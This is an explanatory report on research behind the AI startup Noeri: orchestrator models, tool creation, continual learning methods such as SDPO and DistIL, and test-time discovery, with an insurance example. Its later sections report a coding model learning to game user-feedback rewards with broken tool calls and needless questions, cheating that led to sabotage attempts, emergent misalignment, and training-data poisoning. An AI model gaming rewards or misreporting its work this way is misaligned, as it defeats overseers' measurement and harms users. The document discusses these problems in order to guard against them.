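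The preferences for particular tools have a more serious limit. In one of the paper's examples, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services, so the local search and the two models that can run on the company's own server get weight 1 and the outside services get 0. Because a weight can't be negative, the orchestrator is rewarded for using the favoured tools but isn't directly penalised for sending a confidential file elsewhere. It might also get more reward by calling a favoured tool more often than the task requires. An insurer with medical details in its claim letters would be safer removing the outside services from the list.

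#### Made-up businesses as training grounds

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can score, and few existing tasks involve long series of tool calls with checkable results. Su and colleagues generated 4,063 such tasks in ten fields, including finance, medicine, railways and restaurants. For each field, a language model created a database and 14 to 25 tools for reading and changing it. One database lists films with their running times, languages and screen formats. The model then generated things a customer might want, turned them into specific requests and wrote the tool calls that would fulfil each one. Another model made the requests harder by adding conditions.

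The researchers discarded a task if the listed tool calls produced an error, if language models failed it eight times in a row, or if it needed no action. A program marked each attempt by checking that the database ended up in the right state, that the attempt dealt with the right entries, and that it mentioned any facts the customer had to hear. The researchers mixed these tasks with a public collection of questions. They also varied which tools were available and what each one cost, so that the orchestrator couldn't memorise that one model was always the best value.

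This approach resembles the part of Noeri's *Create* aim about systems generating their own training data. It suits work where success produces a definite record, such as a changed booking. An invented insurer could test whether an agent records a claim under the right policy, but its customers would lie, ramble and lose documents only in ways the language model generated.

#### Results on three benchmarks

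Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many disciplines. Su and colleagues used only the questions without images. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for telecoms, shops and airlines. In the table, "basic tools" means search, code and the functions of the simulated businesses, and "all" adds the other language models. Cost and time are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

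| Model in charge | Tools | Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3¢ | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | All | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | All | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | All | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5¢ | 25.6 |

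On the exam, Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1% against GPT-5's 35.1%, and Su and colleagues reported that it was 2.5 times as efficient. On the other two benchmarks it cost about 30% as much as GPT-5. The evidence for its lower cost is stronger than the evidence for its higher scores. A two-point lead on an exam with roughly 2,000 text questions could be chance, and OpenAI had reported a τ²-Bench score for GPT-5 of 84.2%, which is higher than the orchestrator's, though Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce it.

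The small model also called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per problem and GPT-5-mini 1.7 times. Most of its advantage over an unaided 8-billion-weight model comes from access to these models, which raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's exam score from 4.7% to 30.6%. Training then added 6.5 points. It also cut the cost by two thirds, largely by reducing calls to GPT-5 from 6.0 per problem to 1.6. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a small model can learn when calling an expensive one is worth the cost, but gives little support to the idea that small models can replace expensive ones.

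Another test replaced the models under the orchestrator with ones it hadn't used in training, and left out GPT-5. Its exam score fell to 22.0%, still above the 17.8% scored by the best other model directing the same set. Its FRAMES score fell by only 2.5 points. A company that changed suppliers could probably keep its orchestrator, but results on hard questions would depend heavily on how capable the new models were.

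GPT-5 did surprisingly worse with the full set of tools than with fewer. Su and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to pass work to GPT-5-mini. Better instructions might have corrected that, so its result of 21.2% shouldn't be treated as a fair measure of a large model's ability to delegate.

The comparison with GPT-5 is also dated. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the same exam with tools, twice the orchestrator's score. An orchestrator that could call Fable 5.2 would presumably also score higher, but the 2025 experiment doesn't show whether it would outperform Fable 5.2 alone.

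### AgentFlow and the trouble with copying a planner

A month earlier, Choi had worked with Pan Lu and others on a related system, AgentFlow (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*). It divided the work among a planner that picks the next step and tool, an executor that runs the tool, a verifier that decides whether to continue, and a generator that writes the answer. All four used the same open-weight model with 7 billion weights. The team trained only the planner, using reinforcement learning, and gave every decision in an attempt the same reward, based on whether the final answer was right.

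The trained system averaged 57.3% on four sets of search questions, compared with 49.1% for GPT-4o, and 51.5% on maths, compared with 35.1%. It could search the web and run code while GPT-4o answered on its own, so its lead reflects the whole system more than the small model. On medical exam questions, training cut Google searches from 66% of the planner's tool calls to 11%, and the planner turned to Wikipedia and particular web pages instead.

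The most useful experiment compared ways of training the planner, using six benchmarks. The untrained system averaged 38.5%. Using GPT-4o as the planner raised that average by 5.8 points, and training the small planner with reinforcement learning raised it by 17.2, but fine-tuning the small planner to copy GPT-4o's plans lowered it by 19.0. Li and colleagues explain that a planner trained to reproduce the text of good plans doesn't learn to recover when a tool returns something unexpected. This was less of a problem in the distillation studies, because a paraphrase or a maths solution doesn't depend on external responses.

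### The microbiology project behind Noeri

Choi says the small model that beat GPT-5 on the Stanford microbiologists' work also relied on other models. According to Dina, the team had wanted cheaper ways to use OpenAI's models. Wheatley says the small model learned to use OpenAI's older models, and that Choi and Guestrin were surprised when fine-tuning made it better than GPT-5.

The founders don't appear to have published a paper on this project, so outsiders can't tell what the tasks were, how many there were, who judged the results, how much was saved or what GPT-5 had to work with. In the ToolOrchestra experiments, GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 16.4% to 35.1%, depending on the tools and other models it could call. A small model fine-tuned for one laboratory might well beat a general model that has only brief instructions, as the small commonsense model trained on GPT-3's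 output did.

ToolOrchestra is not the missing paper. Su and colleagues worked at Nvidia, Guestrin was not an author, and their tests did not involve a microbiology team. Orchestrator-8B could also call GPT-5, whereas the microbiologists' model, if Wheatley's account is complete, relied on older models and so couldn't have used GPT-5's answers. That would make the microbiology result more impressive, but there is no published evidence for it.

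### Later evidence on small orchestrators

Several research groups have since trained small orchestrators, with widely varying results. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) reports that an orchestrator with 8 billion weights raised the best open-source score on OmniGAIA, a benchmark for agents that handle several kinds of media, from 20.8% to 30.0%. Unlike ToolOrchestra, the system in *Maestro* (2026) uses no large model. Its orchestrator has 4 billion weights and calls five open-weight specialists in subjects such as charts and medicine, each with at most 9 billion weights. The paper reports that this system can match or exceed frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Of the later studies, *Maestro* most directly supports Noeri's technical bet, because the specialists do the work themselves.

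Other results are less favourable. In *E³-Orch* (2026), an orchestrator with 7 billion weights, nearly as many as Nvidia's, scored 7.8% on Humanity's Last Exam. A version with 3 billion scored 5.1% and did worse on every other benchmark too. In early trials for *SciOrch* (2026), which put a small model in charge of 16 commercial ones, a version with 4 billion weights failed to divide problems into valid subtasks, and the team settled on 8 billion. *Maestro* worked with 4 billion, so there is probably no single minimum size.

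The clearest evidence against small orchestrators comes from *AOrchestra* (2026), which varied the model in charge while keeping the same model for the subtasks.

| Model in charge | Model for subtasks | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 3 Flash works alone) | None | 49.1% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | $0.68 |
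| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9% | $0.14 |

Even the untrained small model improved on Gemini 3 Flash working alone, and fine-tuning it helped a lot. Using Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator instead added another 11.5 points for 11 cents more. The cost per correct answer was about $0.99 with either orchestrator, so the small one saved nothing by that measure. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the cost without making the orchestrator any larger, which suggests that most of the money went on the subtasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large but cheap open-weight model, was about as accurate as the fine-tuned combination when handling both orchestration and subtasks, at a fifth of the price.

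For an insurer, a cheap supervisor model is worth using only if it delegates well. If it saves a cent on its own reasoning but then sends the same letter to an expensive model twice, the job costs more overall.

#### A written handbook in place of training

An orchestrator may not need new weights. *SkillOrchestra* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Salesforce, used the same Qwen3-8B model as ToolOrchestra but gave it a written handbook instead of changing its weights. To compile the handbook, the researchers compared successful and failed attempts at the same question and had a language model describe the skill each failed attempt lacked. They then recorded how often each available model succeeded when a step needed that skill.

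If a model has succeeded $\alpha$ times and failed $\beta$ times at a skill, and costs $c$ per use, the orchestrator looks for the highest value of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}-\lambda c,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a large model has interpreted 18 of 20 policy clauses correctly at $0.10 each, and a small one 15 of 20 at $0.01. With $\lambda=1$, the large model wins by 0.80 to 0.74. With $\lambda=2$, the small one wins by 0.73 to 0.70.

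On FRAMES, Qwen3-8B scored 84.3% with the handbook at a total cost of $72.70, while ToolOrchestra's trained version scored 76.3% at $92.70. Learning the handbook also cost about 300 times less than ToolOrchestra's training. With the same tools but no handbook, GPT-5 scored 74.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.9%, and Gemini cost $1,729. FRAMES is the only benchmark on which the paper compares the two methods directly, so ToolOrchestra may be better at other work, such as customer service.

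A handbook has two further advantages for a company like Noeri. A manager can read it, unlike altered weights, and reject a line that sends injury claims to an unreliable model. It can also be reused with a different orchestrator. A handbook that the researchers compiled with a model of 3 billion weights raised a different model's average on three sets of factual questions from 36.5% to 59.8%.

Longer instructions aren't always better, though. In a test on 100 questions, the full handbook gave 79.3%, while a selection matched to the orchestrator's ability gave 85.0%. The researchers think that weaker models misjudge which of many fine-grained skills a step needs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that models become less reliable when given too many constraints. A system that adds a line to an agent's instructions after every mistake would eventually have too many, so it also has to merge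 and delete lines.

*AOrchestra* found a smaller benefit from changing text alone. When the model in charge learned through its context, with no change to its weights, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

*AgentOrch* (2026) reports better results from training, using models that write a complete workflow before any of it runs. Fine-tuning on good workflows improved all five models, and adding reinforcement learning helped only some of them. With the better training method for each model, the average gain was 12.2 points. These results, like *AOrchestra*'s, conflict with AgentFlow's failed attempt to copy GPT-4o. One possible reason is that a model that writes its workflow in advance has less need to react to surprises, but that wouldn't explain *AOrchestra*'s results, because its lead model delegates as it goes.

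*AgentOrch* also let models revise their workflows in response to errors. For three models, about three quarters of the improvement came from fixing errors that a program could detect before the workflow ran. Such checks take little compute, and a company could use them whichever model directed the workflow.

#### Choosing among answers

Some systems ask several small models the same question and pick one of the answers. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *OrchSLM*, studied this with seven models of up to 9 billion weights that never saw each other's work. Accuracy usually peaked with three or four models. Additional models sometimes contributed a right answer that the others missed, but they also added support for wrong ones. Giving more weight to models with a good record helped on all four benchmarks.

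On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, at least one model produced the right answer 78.5% of the time, but the best selection rule picked it only 43.3% of the time. This gap overstates how much a better selection rule could gain, because the questions have four options and seven models guessing at random would include the right one 87% of the time ($1-0.75^7\approx 0.87$). On MATH-500, where a lucky guess is much less likely, the gap was only six points. An insurer that combines several small models therefore needs good records of which model to trust for each kind of letter, and gains little from adding more models.

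### Models that make their own tools

Noeri's *Create* aim includes systems that make their own tools, and recent work suggests that small models can learn to do this. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to both write and use tools. None of Noeri's founders took part, so this is evidence about the aim, not their own methods.

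In the writing tasks, the model sees four solved examples of a puzzle and writes a short program to solve that kind of puzzle, with a description of how to call it. The training algorithm rewards the model according to how many of 16 harder, hidden questions a copy of it can answer by calling the program. In the other tasks, the model has to answer a question after reading only a tool's description. A vague description therefore lowers the model's reward, even if the program works.

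The model averaged 79.9% on ten kinds of puzzle that it hadn't trained on. An untrained model with 30 billion weights, which wrote tools in a simpler way, scored 74.1%. The original model wrote 3,206 tokens per question when it reasoned without a tool. The trained model wrote about 100, because a program could do the calculation and the model didn't have to write it out each time.

Models trained by imitation again did badly on unfamiliar tasks. A model of the same size that learned from GPT-4.1's tools averaged 65.8% on the new puzzles. Another, which learned from a larger model to solve problems by running code, scored 92.2% on the kinds of puzzle it had trained on and 63.2% on the new ones.

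All these puzzles, such as converting a number to another base, have exact answers. Some insurance work does too. A tool that calculates a payout from the repair cost, the excess and the policy limit is easy to test on old claims, and once it is right it stays right until the policy changes. A tool that judges whether a claimant's story is plausible has no comparable test, so Tam and colleagues' method would have no reliable reward to train on.

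## Learning from feedback after a model is in use

An insurer can give its AI agent new instructions and tools without changing the weights of the underlying model. Noeri also advertises AI that trains its own models on a customer's work and keeps improving. The company's research aim *Evolve* covers learning at test time and learning from detailed feedback, and Guestrin has co-written papers on both. Noeri links his research on continual learning to its plans but does not say on its home page which methods it uses.

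### Notes, weights and forgetting

Continual learning, or learning while a model is in use, can take two forms. Suppose an assessor tells the insurer's agent that one garage sends estimates, not final bills. The agent could save a note and read it whenever that garage writes again. The model would stay the same, and deleting the note would undo the lesson. Alternatively, the insurer could train the model on the correction, which would change its weights and make the note unnecessary.

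Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, who study how to evaluate AI systems that keep learning, count both memory features and changes to a model's weights after release as continual learning. They say memory features are already widely used, while changing the weights after release is still a research topic. Many researchers use the term only for changes to the weights, and in that sense ordinary chatbots don't learn from their users. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a model during a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

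Notes are easier to inspect and correct, but the model has to read them each time, and some skills are hard to put into words. Changed weights avoid both problems but can cause forgetting, where new training damages an old ability. In the usual test for forgetting, described in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), researchers train the model on new data at each stage, then test it on all the data so far. Suppose the insurer's model handles 95% of windscreen claims correctly in January. After training on flood claims in February, it gets 90% of those right but only 85% of windscreen claims. If the insurer tested only flood claims, it would miss the ten-point drop.

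### Layers that learn as they read

A standard language model compares each new token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress the earlier text into a fixed-size block of numbers. This keeps the work per token constant, but the block may be too simple to hold what matters in a long text.

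Guestrin worked on an alternative with Yu Sun, a researcher at Stanford. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the block of numbers with a small model that trains on the text as it comes in. At each token $x_t$, the small model tries to reconstruct part of the token's information from a partial view of it. Its weights $W$ then take one training step,

$$W_t = W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1};x_t),$$

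where $\ell$ is the reconstruction error, $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Mamba, a popular recurrent design, stopped getting better at predicting the next token after about 16,000 tokens of text. Networks with the new layers kept improving, as standard models do. The more powerful version of the layer was still slow in practice, because it had to move so much data in and out of memory.

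Sun also led the later work by Tandon and colleagues, who included Choi and Guestrin. Their model trains on the text by predicting each next token, instead of using a separate reconstruction task, and updates its weights after every 1,000 tokens. They chose starting weights that would predict well after such updates. With 128,000 tokens of text, a model with 3 billion weights processed the text 2.7 times faster than the standard design and predicted it slightly better.

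The new model was much worse than the standard design at recalling exact details. When the researchers hid a password in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the standard design found it 99% of the time and the new one 6%. The new model still had full access to the latest 8,000 tokens, which is about 6% of the text, so it probably found the password only when the password was in that window. The updated weights seem to have kept the gist of the earlier text but not the exact password. An insurer could not rely on such a model to recall a policy number from the start of a long file.

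To protect against forgetting, the design updates only the last quarter of the network's blocks during reading and gives each of these blocks a second layer that stays fixed to preserve earlier knowledge. The model returns to its starting weights before each new text, so it could adapt to one claim file but would not become better at claims in general. Training to prepare those starting weights took 3.4 times as long as training a standard model on texts of 8,000 tokens.

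### A model that teaches itself

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published method for teaching a model lessons that last. Guestrin is an author, as are three members of Noeri's founding team, Jonas Hübotter, Andreas Krause and Thomas Kleine Buening. The paper credits Hübotter with conceiving the project. Guestrin joined in December 2025, a month before publication, and mainly advised on its direction and presentation. The method is therefore better evidence of what Noeri's team can do than of Guestrin's contribution.

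They call the method self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. It works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question.
2. It receives feedback on each one. For a program, this might be an error message that reports a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it.
3. The same model reads the question again with the feedback added. If another attempt succeeded, it sees that one as well.
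4. Without writing a new answer, it works out how likely each token of its original attempt now looks.
5. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards these revised ones.

The model with the feedback is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Ordinary distillation needs a stronger model as the teacher, but here the model can teach itself because a mistake is easier to recognise once somebody has pointed it out. Step 4 adds little computing time, because scoring existing text is much faster than writing it. TextGrad uses criticism to change a model's instructions, while SDPO uses it to change the weights, so SDPO requires a model whose weights the customer can train.

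Let $x$ be the question, $f$ the feedback, and $y_{<t}$ the attempt up to token $t$. With $p_w$ for the model's probabilities, training drives down

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\big\|\;\bar p_w(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p(i)\ln\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}.$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The bar means training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could move the teacher's probabilities towards the student's, and the effect of the feedback would be lost.

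#### One score for the whole attempt, or one for each token

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. A Python range stops just before its second number, so this includes $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n", which makes `range(1, n)` the right answer. The mistake is the `+ 1` after `range(1, n`. The probabilities below are made up to show the calculation.

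| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | ln(with ÷ without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| `)` | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

Training makes the plus sign less likely and the closing bracket more likely. This position adds about 0.83 to the loss, while positions where teacher and student agree add nothing. In the real example, Qwen3-8B located the error this way, although no one had shown it a corrected version of the code.

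The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's single score with the group's average, much as ToolOrchestra's training did. If one of four attempts is right, it gets $1-0.25=0.75$ and the others get −0.25. Every token in a wrong attempt gets −0.25, including the many that were fine. If all four attempts fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them, but with SDPO it can still learn from the error messages.

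For the insurer, GRPO would use only the fact that an assessor sent a letter back. SDPO could also use the assessor's comment that the garage's figure was an estimate, and that extra detail could matter a lot to a company with few letters.

#### Results, and where the older method won

The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of recent contest questions. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts.

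These figures measure learning through practice more than skill on new problems. The model trained on the same problems it was later graded on, and half of the grading tests provided feedback during training. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.5% without such practice, so the model's lead over it means little. But the comparison with GRPO is fair, since both methods had the same opportunity to practice.

The type of feedback made a large difference. In an experiment with shorter training, the model reached 39.9% with only the output from running its code, 42.6% with only a successful attempt, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's instructions lowered the score to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat that attempt.

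In another set of tests, SDPO received no written feedback and learned only by comparing failed attempts with successful ones. The table gives the best accuracy on new questions within five hours of training.

| Subject | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
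| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Choosing tool calls | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GRPO did better than SDPO in biology with both models, and in choosing tool calls with Olmo. Much of SDPO's average lead comes from one chemistry result. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, which would make the trained model cheaper to run. In one example, GRPO's answer was 5,549 tokens long and contained "Wait" 25 times, while SDPO's was correct and took 764 tokens.

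Very small models gained little from SDPO, and one with 1.5 billion weights did better with GRPO. A weak model apparently can't use feedback well enough to teach itself. If Noeri used SDPO, this would limit how small its specialised models could be, although mixing in GRPO's scores helped the weakest model in a further test.

The teacher also has to change slowly. When it changed as fast as the student, the best score on the programming problems was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Training with a teacher that never changed gave 48.8%, and with one that stayed close to its starting point, 50.6%.

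#### The test of forgetting

After the programming training, Hübotter and colleagues tested the models on four kinds of task that it had not covered.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Hard everyday requests | 14.0 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Broad knowledge | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Average | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.4 |

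The paper concludes that such methods avoid catastrophic forgetting, which is fair if that means losing an old skill entirely, but the creative-writing score still fell by about a fifth. Fine-tuning on answers written by the teacher lowered the average further, to 41.4. One likely reason is that SDPO trains on the student's own answers, so it can correct a mistake with a smaller change to the model. Danqi Chen, another member of Noeri's founding team, co-wrote a 2025 paper on how this kind of training reduces forgetting.

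The experiment covered one round of training on one kind of task. Noeri's customers would need many rounds, and the experiment can't show whether the small losses add up. The feedback was also accurate and came from a computer. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may learn nothing useful from misleading feedback. They left long agent tasks for later work.

Cursor, which makes a commercial AI coding tool, has since used a similar method to train its model on agent runs of more than 100,000 tokens, according to pueding's *Cursor Composer 2.5*. Cursor inserts a short hint where the agent went wrong, and trains the model towards the predictions it makes with the hint. This suggests that the method works beyond short contest problems, but it does not suggest that Noeri uses it.

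### Whether each step is an improvement

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (June 2026), Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad criticised SDPO by proving that a small training step towards a better teacher can make the student worse. All three work at the University of Southern California, and none is on Noeri's founding-team list.

They explain the problem using an example with three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The version below uses made-up probabilities, with a teacher that is much better than the student on average. The last two columns show the result of one small step with SDPO's objective and one with their alternative, DistIL.

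| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After SDPO step | After DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 60% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 55% | 1% | 44.5% | 49.6% |
| Bad | 0 | 40% | 39% | 48.3% | 39.9% |
| Average reward | | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.295 | 0.353 |

After the SDPO step, the bad answer is more likely than before, although the teacher rates it slightly less likely than the student does. If $s$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, an idealised step of size $\eta$ (here 0.1) gives

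$$s'(y)=s(y)\Big[1+\eta\Big(\ln\frac{q(y)}{s(y)}-m\Big)\Big],$$

where $m$ is the student's average value of the logarithm. The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so its logarithm is −4.01, which pulls the average down to −2.09. The bad answer's logarithm is −0.03. That is well above average, so the bad answer gains probability that the mediocre one loses.

DistIL instead minimises $-\sum_y q(y)\ln s(y)$, the same quantity as in classic distillation. An idealised step then moves the student straight towards the teacher, $s'(y)=s(y)+\eta\,(q(y)-s(y))$, and raises the student's average reward if the teacher's is higher. The proof assumes small steps, a student flexible enough to move in the teacher's direction, and a fixed set of situations in which the student has to choose. The last assumption is strong for language models, because changing early words changes the situations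 that follow.

The second criticism is that SDPO corrects each token according to the disagreement at that point, ignoring how those early words can lead to trouble later. If a program starts with an unsuitable method, the errors may not appear until 50 lines later. Agrawal and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which SDPO's kind of update stays at an average reward of 1/3, while one that also corrects the first step for its later effects reaches 2/5. DistIL includes this correction, but Hübotter and colleagues had tried a similar one in SDPO and found no measurable benefit.

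The first problem affects the intermediate versions of the model more than the final one. In the three-answer example, repeated SDPO steps towards a fixed teacher would still end at the teacher's average of 0.605. In real training the teacher changes too, so even that result is not certain. The intermediate versions matter when a system keeps learning in use, because customers deal with each of them.

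DistIL's measured advantage is modest. The table gives average accuracy, using the best result within five hours for the science questions.

| Test | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Four sciences, Olmo3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |

Some of these differences could come from variation between training runs. In biology with Qwen3-8B, DistIL scored 3.0 points higher than SDPO, but SDPO's score on that test differed by 6.8 points between the original paper (56.8%) and this one (63.6%). DistIL's clearer practical benefit may be that it needs only examples of the teacher's choices, not their probabilities. The insurer could therefore use an experienced assessor as the teacher, or a closed model if the model's terms allowed it.

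### Gaming the score

Both methods assume that the feedback reflects what the company wants, but feedback from live work is often only a rough proxy for that. In March 2026, Cursor reported that it collects billions of tokens from people using its coding model, turns their reactions into rewards, and can release a newly trained version every five hours. In a comparison run with real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

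The model also learned to raise its score without doing better work. According to daily.dev, which summarises Cursor's post, it learned to make broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, and to respond with needless questions instead of attempting an edit. Cursor considers the problem especially serious in live training, because the model can exploit a flaw in any part of the system that collects and scores its work. According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor tests each new version before release to catch anything that has become worse.

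An insurer might reward its agent for avoiding complaints. People complain about claims the agent wrongly rejects but rarely about those it wrongly approves, so the agent could improve its score by approving almost everything. Written feedback would not solve this, because if most comments came from claimants angry about a rejection, SDPO would also train the model towards approval.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage.

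### Harmful data that passes screening

Training data can cause similar damage. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also occurs under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

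Harmful data might get through even if it is screened before the model learns from it. For example, a fraud ring could send an insurer many invented claims that each look ordinary but together train its model to approve claims from a particular garage. A screen that checks each claim separately for dangerous content would find none.

Such an attack would be difficult because the fraudsters would have little control over which letters enter the training data. But a model can be unsafe even if its training data passes a check, so the company also has to test the trained model. The tests have to cover more than claims, since emergent misalignment appears in responses to unrelated requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue more broadly for repeated testing, because a test at release can't detect changes from later learning.

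### The safeguards Noeri describes

Noeri has described two safeguards, human approval of every change and measurements on the customer's own traffic. Its home page does not mention tests for forgetting, screening of training data or defences against gaming. It does say that the company runs every experiment "in production", which normally means in systems people are already using.

Measurements on live traffic would probably reveal a drop in quality on common letters but could easily miss one on rare claims. At Cursor's fastest pace, a manager would also have to review about 34 new versions a week. The insurer could make that review more useful by testing every new version on a fixed set of independently judged letters that is kept out of training and includes plenty of rare cases.

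## Training a model on one unsolved problem

An insurer needs its agent to handle nearly every letter well, so training the model for a good average makes sense. But a mathematician looking for a tighter bound, or an engineer looking for a faster program, needs only one excellent answer. If the best known solution to a problem scores 100, a model that scores 10 on 999 attempts and 101 on the remaining one has discovered a better solution, while a model that scores 95 on every attempt has not.

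*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method built around this difference. The method, TTT-Discover, is a form of test-time training in which the model practises on a single unsolved problem. Choi and Guestrin are both authors, and Guestrin jointly advised the work, but none of the five core contributors is on Noeri's founding-team list. In a passage that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter, Noeri writes that its work on test-time training showed that learning after deployment can "lead to new discoveries". The company does not say that its product uses TTT-Discover.

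### How the search works

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. A run goes like this:

1. The system picks eight earlier solutions from a store. At the start, the store holds only an empty, random or existing solution, depending on the problem.
2. The model reads the problem and one of these solutions, then makes 64 attempts to improve on it. Each attempt consists of reasoning followed by code.
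3. A program checks and scores every attempt. Invalid ones get zero.
4. The system adds the new solutions to the store.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights once, using all 512 scores.
6. After 50 rounds, the researchers keep the best solution found at any point. The trained model has done its job.

That makes 25,600 attempts for about $500, or two cents each. To save computation, the training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a much smaller set of added weights.

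The rule for picking earlier solutions resembles one used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Each solution $s$ gets the value

$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

$Q(s)$ is the best score reached by any attempt starting from $s$, or the score of $s$ if the model has not yet tried to improve it. $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher in the store, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. $n(s)$ counts how often the model has built on $s$ or its descendants, and $T$ counts how often it has built on any solution.

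Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and $T$ is 15. Solution A has led to a score of 0.80, has $P=0.5$ and has been built on nine times, so its value is 0.82. Solution B scores 0.70 and has $P=0.4$, but it has never been built on, so its value is 0.86 and it goes next. If the best result from B is again 0.70, B's value falls to about 0.78 and A again has the higher value. Earlier versions of the rule used the average score of a solution's descendants. This one uses the best score, because a starting point that usually fails is still worth keeping if it once led to a good result.

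### Favouring the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning would work poorly here because it hardly distinguishes a breakthrough from a competent attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a program whose record running time is 2,000 microseconds. Getting down to 1,900 might take a new idea, yet the two scores are nearly equal. Their objective therefore weights each attempt $a$ exponentially by its score $R(a)$:

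$$w(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\text{average of }e^{\beta R}\text{ over the group}}.$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if $w(a)-1$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also penalizes the model for drifting far from the original model. The table shows the calculation for a made-up group of four attempts, where each attempt's score is 1,000 divided by its running time.

| Attempt | Score | Score minus group average | $w-1$ with $\beta=2$ | $w-1$ with $\beta=100$ |
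|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken program | 0 | −0.38 | −0.57 | −1.00 |
| Two programs that match the record | 0.500 each | +0.12 | +0.17 | −0.75 |
| Program that takes 1,900 microseconds | 0.526 | +0.14 | +0.23 | +2.50 |

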